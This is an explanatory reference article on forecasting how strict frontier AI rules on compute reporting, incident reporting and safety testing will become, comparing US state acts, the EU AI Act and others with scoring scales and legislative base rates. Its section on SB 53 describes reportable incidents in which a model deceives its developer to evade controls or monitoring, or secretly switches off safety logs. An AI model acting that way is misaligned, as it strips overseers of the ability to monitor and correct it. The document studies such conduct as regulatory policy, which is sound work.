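# Forecasting how strict compute-reporting, incident-reporting and safety-testing rules for frontier AI developers will become

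## What do these obligations require, and which are already law?

Frontier AI regulation applies to companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. Statutes usually call such a company a frontier developer and identify it by the amount of computation used to train its models, and sometimes also by its revenue. Three duties have recurred in this law since 2023. Compute reporting requires a developer to tell an authority about large training runs or the hardware used for them. Incident reporting requires it to notify an authority, and sometimes the public, of defined safety failures within a set time. Pre-deployment testing requires the developer, an independent body or a government to examine a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release.

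As of late 2026, the European Union requires some form of compute reporting, incident reporting and safety testing from frontier AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted versions of incident reporting and testing, but only California's act is in force. No US federal statute imposes any of the three duties.

### Training compute and who counts as a frontier developer

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make operations per second the car's speed.

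For most language models, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in EU law but below the 10^26 threshold in the American state acts, so the model is regulated as a frontier model in the EU but not under those acts. A chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster of 50,000 such chips would need 58 days.

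Legislators worry about danger, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet, whereas compute is measurable. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold roughly tracks capability, because more compute tends to improve performance, with occasional surprising jumps. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and an outsider can verify the amount afterwards. Runs above a high threshold also cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so such a threshold exempts universities and small firms.

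The same article is candid about the weaknesses. Compute does not track every risk, it predicts harm only loosely, and better algorithms can bring down the amount that an advanced model needs. Its authors therefore recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the number. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar worry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's present law. In the veto message, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* quotes, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

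EU law deals with this by letting the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to revise the definitions. This route is slower because the legislature has to act before any revision takes effect.

### What a developer hands over, and to whom

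Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that a model will meet it. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to send the Commission a notice, with information showing that the threshold applies, possibly months before the model exists.

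The American state acts use compute only to determine which developers they cover. A developer has to calculate its compute to know whether it is covered, but neither California's act nor New York's requires it to report the figure to anyone.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. For example, a developer must report a model running inside the company that has been switching off the logs its safety team relies on and concealing this, if that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The report can be very short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the company finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury,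 it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Much depends on what qualifies. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
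- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" is also defined numerically, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident under the first heading if nobody is hurt. California will probably receive few reports, at least as long as developers read the definitions literally. The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, beginning in January 2027.

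SB 53 prescribes no particular safety test, but it requires large frontier developers, meaning those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. For example, the system card (the technical document companies already issue with a new model) might include a passage on how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses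 internally, normally every three months.

The act does not forbid a release when the results are bad, but a large developer can face a civil penalty if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less in its framework than it does in practice.

### The duties in force or enacted

California's SB 53, from which the other two state acts descend, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025, then signed a negotiated amendment that replaced most of the original text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,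 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the third act, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The European duties are mainly in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to affect the whole EU market. China regulates through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, and South Korea through the AI Basic Act.

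| Law | Scope | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the AI Office | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risk; report incidents; secure the model | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act; CSIS |
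| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and test summaries; report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | California Legislature; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York: RAISE Act | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
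| Illinois: SB 315 | As California | As New York, plus an annual independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |
| China: Interim Measures | Public generative AI services able to sway opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Security assessment and filing with the internet regulator | None specific to AI; general cybersecurity rules apply | Fines under cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 | Text of the Measures |
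| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP, under the Act's decree | Assess and reduce risk over the model's life; run a system for handling incidents; send results to the ministry | No fixed number of days | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period | 22 January 2026 | Text of the Act and decree |

Of the rules aimed specifically at frontier models, the EU's have the broadest scope. Their threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and the harms a provider must report include violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. The Act itself is brief, and the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that signatories can use to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number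 of providers with systemic-risk models. CSIS reports that this chapter gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for damage to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Code also calls for outside evaluation of models, unless the provider can show that it could not find qualified evaluators or that the model resembles one already accepted as safe. A company that declines to sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and demonstrate compliance in another way.

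Between the American acts the wording is often identical, down to the 50 casualties and the billion dollars, so the departures from the shared text deserve attention. One is the moment at which the clock starts. California counts its 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which may be well before its engineers agree on what happened. Illinois adopted the reasonable-belief test too. (CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day period; the enacted text says 72 hours.)

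New York also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and large developers pay for it in proportional shares. These developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's rules could become stricter without a new vote in the legislature.

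Under both the California and New York acts, a developer of any size that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would face no fine under either act for ignoring these duties.

Unlike the other two, Illinois requires an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted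 copy. The audit covers compliance with the act's framework and transparency section, so the auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do, but has no duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities or judge whether it is safe to release.

China's Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public and focus mostly on the content those services produce. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. Officials review the filing and can in practice hold a product back, which no American state office can do on safety grounds. The rules have no compute threshold, so the provider of a small public chatbot may need to file, while a company that only uses a huge model internally may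 not. Incident reporting falls under general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have given most network operators four hours to report a serious incident.

South Korea's AI Basic Act looks closer to the American acts on paper, since its decree also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer above that threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine, for ignoring a correction order, is 30 million won, which is trivial for a firm of this size. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

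### The federal government and CAISI

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to report training compute, disclose safety incidents or test models before release. Federal arrangements are voluntary, and most run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to CSIS, by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models' capabilities and national security implications before public release. CAISI can test only what a company chooses to give it, and it has no power to stop a launch.

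The White House briefly considered a firmer requirement after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and officials began to study a process in which developers would have to prove such models safe before release. The executive order issued in June set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. That same month, CSIS reports, the government used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Federal officials can therefore intervene in particular cases when they choose, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Such interventions are harder to forecast than a standing duty with a threshold and a deadline.

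For now, the states set these rules in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the California, New York and Illinois acts cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it has its offices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three acts a de facto national standard. That seems right for a company with one model and one release date, but Congress could remove the standard through preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. SB 53 itself provides that it gives way to the extent that federal law preempts it.

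### Why anyone forecasts these rules

Developers forecast these rules because compliance takes time to build. Before its first Illinois audit, a large developer needs a framework it can follow, records an outsider can check, and an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety and no financial tie to the company. Whether it prepares for that standard or a stricter one depends on what rules it expects next. The New York office might add reporting duties, another state might require tests by an independent body, or Congress might override the state laws, in which case some of the money spent on compliance would be wasted.

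When legislators write a compute threshold into a statute, they implicitly forecast how large training runs will become. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today. If training runs keep growing, the same threshold will cover many more models, including some no longer near the frontier, and a law that its sponsors described as narrow will become broad without being amended. California's Department of Technology has to consider this every year, and it must also aim for definitions that let developers determine before training starts whether the law will apply.

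Risk analysts have a different use for these forecasts. An estimate of the chance that a dangerous model reaches the public by 2030 depends on assumptions, stated or not, about whether anyone outside the company will have examined the model first, how soon an authority will learn of a near miss, and what that authority can do about it. Under the state acts as enacted, an attorney general can sue a large developer over a missing report or a broken promise, but no state official can order it to keep a model off the market because of alarming test results. An analyst who assumes such a power for 2030 is assuming a law that no American state has passed.

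## How can the stringency of a rule be measured?

Illinois's law sets a fixed deadline for incident reports and requires an annual audit, whereas the EU AI Act covers models trained with less compute and allows much larger fines. People could reasonably disagree about which law is stricter.

Stringency means how much a rule demands, of whom, and with what checks and penalties. An analyst has to break it into parts before measuring it, let alone forecasting it. Seven parts cover most of what matters for frontier AI:

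- coverage: which developers and models the duty reaches;
- legal force: whether the rule binds or only recommends;
- content: how much a developer must test or disclose;
- timing: how soon it must act;
- checking: who, if anyone, examines what the developer claims;
- blocking: whether an authority can hold back or withdraw a model;
- cost: what a breach costs the developer.

These parts can vary independently, even within one statute. SB 53's duty to report incidents, for example, has broad coverage, but a start-up with little revenue faces no fine for breaching it.

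### From counting laws to coding duties

The crudest measure is the number of AI laws passed. Stanford University's AI Index, a widely cited annual collection of AI statistics, counts the AI-related bills that G20 countries pass. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index's count covers only eleven of the twenty jurisdictions it studies. A count shows how active legislatures are, but a law that creates a study commission adds as much to it as one that creates a licensing regime. The count can even rise when developers' duties shrink, as it would if Congress passed one weak statute that overrode the three state acts.

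*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies five instruments: the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110, China's Interim Measures, and bills in Canada and Brazil. It excludes voluntary guidance, draws on consultations with regulators and independent experts, and codes each instrument on eleven metrics, including reach, enforcement, sanctions and stakeholder consultation. It classifies China and the United States as regulating particular technologies, and the other three as combining rules for technologies with rules for applications. This distinction helps describe a regime, but it cannot rank regimes by stringency because neither type is stricter than the other. The sample is also out of date. The American order is no longer in force, Canada's bill never became law, and Brazil's had still not passed by July 2026.

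Schwab and colleagues code rules in finer detail. They cover twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They read the primary texts of 101 instruments that were public by 30 July 2026. They generally made one record for each section on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and coded who bears the duty, how strongly it is worded and whether it is in binding law. When a completed search found no rule, they recorded a confirmed absence so that readers could distinguish it from a gap in the search.

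Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six were binding, and only two of those placed a testing duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Counting testing provisions would therefore overstate how strict the rules are. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide coverage in all four areas without any binding law.

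The mapping has several acknowledged limits. Because it counts sections, a wordy instrument produces more records than a terse one, so the totals show where text is dense and are a poor guide to where duties are strong. The sample excludes American and Chinese instruments. The definitions come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain the EU's full coverage. Legal form can also overstate or understate how strict a rule is in practice. For example, a Japanese expert told the team that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

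### Turning codes into scores

To compare how strict two regimes are, a forecaster needs an ordered scale as well as categories. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides one designed for seven countries and the EU. An evaluator fixes the set of official instruments as of a stated date, then scores it against 25 criteria in five categories. Each sub-criterion gets a mark from 1 (a proper search shows that the provision is absent) to 5 (the provision is fully specified), and each mark must cite the text behind it. If the search settles nothing, the item is marked "not scorable", so that a country doesn't lose marks because its documents are hard to find.

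The framework separates legal force from detail. The EU and South Korean acts each receive 5 for legal force, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed official guidance, receives 2. The paper scores only this comparison and gives no full country results. By default, the framework excludes subnational law, so a US score would omit SB 53 and both of its successors unless the evaluator declares a wider scope.

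Under the default weights, making guidance legally binding barely changes the overall score, though it would be a very large change for a developer. Each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the total, and that weight is split equally at each level below. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under one of six criteria in its category, so its share of the total is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. If Singapore made its guidance binding and changed nothing else, its mark for legal force would rise from 2 to 5, but its overall score would rise by no more than 0.025 on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise reading the category results before the total, and this arithmetic supports their advice.

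The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by researchers at Beijing institutions, uses no weights and gives no overall score or ranking. It covers 24 countries, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026, and builds 22 indicators from 130 yes-or-no facts. On each indicator, a country gets the highest tier, from S down to D, whose listed conditions it meets. The report classes S and A as relatively stable arrangements. Sixteen countries reached those tiers for setting standards, six for incident reporting and five for controls on deployment.

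The tier conditions mix law with practice, which makes them awkward for forecasting stringency. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of an incident it has handled. A country with a channel but no recorded incident is in tier B, whether or not reporting is legally required. A new reporting statute could therefore leave a country's tier unchanged until it has publicly recorded an incident it handled. On testing, a country can reach tier A if its institutions have published results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and from tests of whole systems or agents, even if no law requires testing. The World Internet Conference calls its subject governance readiness, which is a fair name because a country with active laboratories and weak law can do well.

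### Scales for testing, compute and incidents

A shorter measure is enough for compute reporting, incident reporting and safety testing. The testing ladder and the two scales beside it were devised for this reference.

| Level | Testing ladder | Compute reporting | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| 1 | Publish a safety framework | Calculate compute to learn whether the law applies, but report it to nobody | Report serious incidents, with no fixed deadline or no penalty |
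| 2 | Test and disclose results | Notify an authority when a model crosses the threshold | Fixed deadline and a penalty |
| 3 | Independent audit | Report large runs or hardware on a continuing basis | Deadline of 72 hours or less and a penalty |
| 4 | Government test before release | An authority verifies the figures | As level 3, and near misses count too |
| 5 | Government approval or power to block | | |

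A law scores the highest level it makes compulsory, so voluntary testing does not count. SB 53 scores 2 on the testing ladder because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Illinois will reach level 3 when its audits begin in 2028. The EU AI Act scores 2, although companies that sign the Code of Practice accept outside evaluation in many cases. CAISI tests American models by agreement, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, so both national governments score 0. China scores 5 for public services that could sway opinion, because its regulator can hold back a filing. The levels are not cumulative, since a country can require approval, as China does, without requiring a published safety framework.

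The ladder records who examines a model but little about how thoroughly they examine it. For example, the Illinois audit reaches level 3 even though the auditor does not have to test the model. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on safety testing name the test but do not specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failing. A government test without a pass mark could be less strict than a demanding test that the developer runs itself.

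On compute reporting, the state acts are at level 1 and the EU is at level 2. The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have been at level 3, because it required ongoing reports on training and on large computing clusters.

The incident scale adapts a test from Schwab and colleagues, who say a working duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 operative provisions in their sample, 19 stated no consequence and only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. The EU's duty on general-purpose models, in Article 55 of the AI Act, fails the test because it is backed by fines but requires reports only "without undue delay". They argue that without a deadline, there is no point at which a provider is in breach. That slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could surely treat six months of silence as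 undue delay. But a company that reports after three weeks could argue that it complied with Article 55, and it would not have that argument in Illinois, so the Act is at level 1.

California's 15-day reporting deadline puts it at level 2. New York and Illinois reach level 3, and none of the three states reaches level 4. An earlier comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in either SB 53 or the EU regime. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers comes close, though, because it doesn't require an injury.

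### Scoring three laws

The next table rates SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act from 0 to 3 on each of the seven dimensions. The ratings are this reference's own judgements. They cover each text as enacted, regardless of its start date, and exclude the EU's voluntary Code.

| Dimension | What the marks mean | SB 53 | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1: above 10^26 FLOP, heavier duties only for high-revenue firms. 2: lower threshold or no revenue test. 3: both, and an authority can designate further models | 1 | 1 | 3 |
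| Legal force | 1: guidance. 2: condition of government contracts. 3: statute | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Content | 1: publish a framework. 2: also publish summaries of risk assessments. 3: the law itself requires tests of the model | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Timing of incident reports | 1: no fixed period. 2: more than 72 hours. 3: 72 hours or less | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Checking | 1: the developer alone. 2: an authority may examine the model. 3: an independent party must check every year | 1 | 3 | 2 |
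| Blocking | 0: nobody. 1: an authority may seek withdrawal after release. 2: it may stop a release. 3: it must approve every release | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of a breach | 1: up to $1 million. 2: up to $3 million. 3: a share of turnover | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Some of these marks are debatable. The EU gets 1 for blocking because the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model already on the market and fine it for refusing. Illinois scores higher than the EU for checking because its audit must happen every year, whereas the AI Office chooses when to examine a model. Someone who thinks testing a model matters more than auditing paperwork would reverse those two marks.

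The combined score is a weighted average of the marks. The table below shows it for three sets of weights, then repeats the second set for an EU provider that has signed the Code. Signing raises the EU's mark for timing from 1 to 2 and its mark for checking from 2 to 3.

| Weights | SB 53 | SB 315 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| 35% each on timing and checking, 6% on each of the rest | 1.47 | 2.58 | 1.83 |
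| 35% each on coverage and cost, 6% on each of the rest | 1.18 | 1.71 | 2.70 |
| As the second row, with the EU Code counted | 1.47 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

With equal weights, the EU ranks first. A risk analyst who cares most about how soon outsiders learn of a problem might choose the second row, where Illinois is well ahead. A company lawyer worried about exposure might choose the third, where the EU is far stricter. To find where Illinois and the EU tie, let t be the combined weight on timing and checking, split equally, with the remainder spread evenly over the other five dimensions. Illinois then scores 3t + 1.6(1 − t) and the EU scores 1.5t + 2.6(1 − t), so they tie at t = 0.4. Under equal weights t is about 0.29, so a moderate shift of weight toward timing and checking would reverse the order.

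Illinois matches or exceeds California on every dimension, so no choice of weights can make California's law the stricter of the two. The ranking of Illinois and the EU, however, depends on the weights. California can rank above the EU only because of its fixed deadline, and timing would need more than 54 percent of the total weight if the other six dimensions shared the rest equally.

The choice of what to score matters about as much as the weights. Counting the Code cuts Illinois's lead in the second row from 0.75 to 0.05, which is so small that one debatable mark could reverse it. Scores also depend on the date. On 1 December 2026 Illinois would score 0 throughout, because its act will not yet be in force. During 2027, before Illinois's framework and audit duties begin, any lead over California would come from a shorter deadline and higher fines.

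The marks also don't show how much the rules differ. Illinois and the EU are one point apart on cost, but for a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single repeat violation. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly caution that their own anchors rank provisions without establishing equal steps between them, yet averaging treats the steps as equal.

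### Forecasting the parts, or fixing the weights

A prediction that American rules will be "stricter by 2030" is too vague to check. Suppose Congress overrides the state acts and requires a government test before release, but does not require incident reporting. A developer in Illinois would move from level 3 to level 4 on the testing scale, and from level 3 to level 0 on the incident scale. Forecasters who predicted stricter rules and those who predicted looser ones could both claim to have been right.

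It is better to forecast each dimension separately. An analyst can estimate the probability that a US law in force on 1 January 2029 requires an independent audit of large frontier developers, that one sets an incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours or less, and that one lets an authority stop a release. Two people could look up the answer to each question and agree on it. However, separate forecasts omit the connections between duties, which often appear in the same bill. If an audit requirement and a power to block releases each have a 30 percent chance, multiplying the two gives a 9 percent chance of both, but this is correct only if they are independent. If both depend on one bill passing, the joint chance could be close to 30 percent, so an analyst who needs the combination should forecast it directly.

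When a single number is unavoidable, for instance because a risk model has room for only one regulatory variable, the weights have to be set before scoring. Prabhakar and colleagues allow custom weights only if the evaluator declares them in advance, justifies them by the research question and reports the result under the default weights too. A forecaster should settle the scope at the same time: the cutoff date, whether state law and voluntary codes count, and how to treat duties that are enacted but not yet in force. It also helps to have two people score the same text independently and to publish how far they agreed before they discussed it. If they differ by a point on how to score the Illinois audit today, a forecast that the index will rise by half a point by 2029 means little.

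## How do analysts set the lower and upper ends of a plausible range?

A plausible range is the span of outcomes an analyst treats as possible enough to plan for. It needs a probability to be of much use. "Between level 0 and level 3, with 80 percent confidence" tells a company what to prepare for, and lets a reader check later how often such ranges held. An analyst can build one in six steps:

1. Fix the jurisdiction, the date and the dimension.
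2. Take the law now in force as the reference point, and ask how it could disappear.
3. List drafted proposals to find the demanding end.
4. Start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened.
5. Adjust for present conditions.
6. State the result as quantiles, usually 10, 50 and 90 percent.

A quantile is a value with a given share of the probability at or below it. On the testing ladder, the 10 percent quantile is the lowest level at which the probabilities, added up from level 0, reach 10 percent. The range from the 10 percent quantile to the 90 percent quantile contains about 80 percent of the probability.

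### The question and its two ends

The date a forecast is for can matter as much as the politics. Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, so forecasts for that day and the day before would differ by at least one level even if Illinois policymakers' views stayed the same.

Current law is a natural starting point, but a plausible range should extend below it because governments do remove rules. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI act aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the legislature then postponed the act's main duties to mid-2026. It later replaced the act with a narrower one. Governor Jared Polis had already told legislators of his reservations when he signed the original, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

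How easily a rule can be undone depends on its legal form. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day. A state statute usually lasts until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The analyst should estimate the probability of each of these three events.

To set the upper end, analysts look at rules that legislators and researchers have already proposed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced one bill that month on testing models before deployment and another requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlining rules that would at first require notice of a training run, then a risk assessment, and then government approval. Safety testing would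 move from developers' own tests to independent tests, and then to a regulator's decision on release. Auditors would also check the largest data centres for unreported training.

Belfield expected these steps to build on existing duties. Some of those duties came from Executive Order 14110, which lasted only four more months. The steps still show what a strict regime would contain, but they were a poor guide to whether the rules would become stricter or looser.

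A list of drafts can also miss government actions that need no bill, such as the June 2026 export control directive against two Anthropic models, which the administration lifted within weeks. Analysts can ignore such episodes if they are forecasting only standing duties, but they need to include them when estimating whether a government might stop a release.

### Base rates for bills

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 percent) became law. The CCIA campaigns for a single national rule, so it has some interest in making state activity look large, though that would not obviously distort the share enacted.

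MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, found nearly the same rate. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills over the full year. Its earlier tally, in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), was 136 laws from 1,136 bills. Those figures are so close to the trade group's that the two organizations may draw on overlapping lists.

A more independent check comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that tracked only bills likely to affect private companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that legislatures had passed 20 of 210 such bills. Nine of the 20 still awaited a governor's signature, eight of them in California. MultiState's later list of new mandates on companies includes only five of those eight, so the share that became law was probably nearer 8 percent. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found that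 22 of 260 measures had passed by late June 2025, when some legislatures were still sitting.

The federal rate is much lower. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–24 and 275 completed.

| Class | Introduced | Passed | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% | MultiState |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | MultiState |
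| State AI bills, 2025 (CCIA's count) | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% | Broadband Breakfast |
| State AI bills affecting companies, 2025 | 210 | 20, nine unsigned | 9.5% | Gluck and colleagues |
| State AI measures, to 27 June 2025 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | Brookings |
| All federal measures, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% | LegiScan |

These rates depend on how bills are counted. MultiState counts New York's paired bills twice when legislators introduce them but once when they pass, which lowers the rate. Many states also carry bills over into a second year, so some that had not passed by December 2025 could still have passed in 2026. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, reports that 636 of 19,316 bills (3.3 percent) passed in the same Congress that LegiScan covers. His figure presumably differs from LegiScan's because he includes resolutions and other measures that never needed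 to become law.

That Congress was also unusually unproductive. Congresses since 1989 have averaged more than 380 laws, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). If the same number of bills had been introduced, 380 laws would be 2 percent of them. The Fulcrum, a news site about American politics, points out that a count of signed bills also misses much of what Congress enacts, because Congress now tends to fold several bills into one long one. A frontier AI provision could pass inside a defence bill while the bill that first contained it is recorded as a failure.

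### Why frontier-safety bills fit neither class

Most state AI laws have little in common with SB 53. MultiState found that 67 of the 144 laws from 2025 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), which few legislators want to defend. Only 28 placed specific requirements on private developers or deployers, and two of those were frontier-safety laws. The 12 percent rate is therefore based mainly on bills that faced weaker opposition.

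The 1.4 percent federal rate counts thousands of bills that members of Congress introduce without expecting them to pass, often to please a constituency or stake out a position. A bipartisan bill whose sponsor chairs the relevant task force has better odds than that average, but the rate doesn't show how much better.

A narrower class would fit better, but it contains very few bills. Gluck and colleagues label only six or seven of the bills they tracked (2.9 percent) as concerning frontier or foundation models. Two of them, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law, a rate of around 30 percent. If an analyst initially treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, two enactments out of seven bills give an 80 percent range of about 15 to 54 percent. Adding the bills labeled "AI safety" would enlarge the class to as many as 20 and could cut the rate to about 10 percent.

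The outcomes of the seven bills are also not independent. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a year later SB 53, from the same sponsor, became law. Counting bills gives one failure and one success, but for a forecast of whether California would regulate frontier developers by 2026, the two bills were a single campaign that succeeded on its second attempt.

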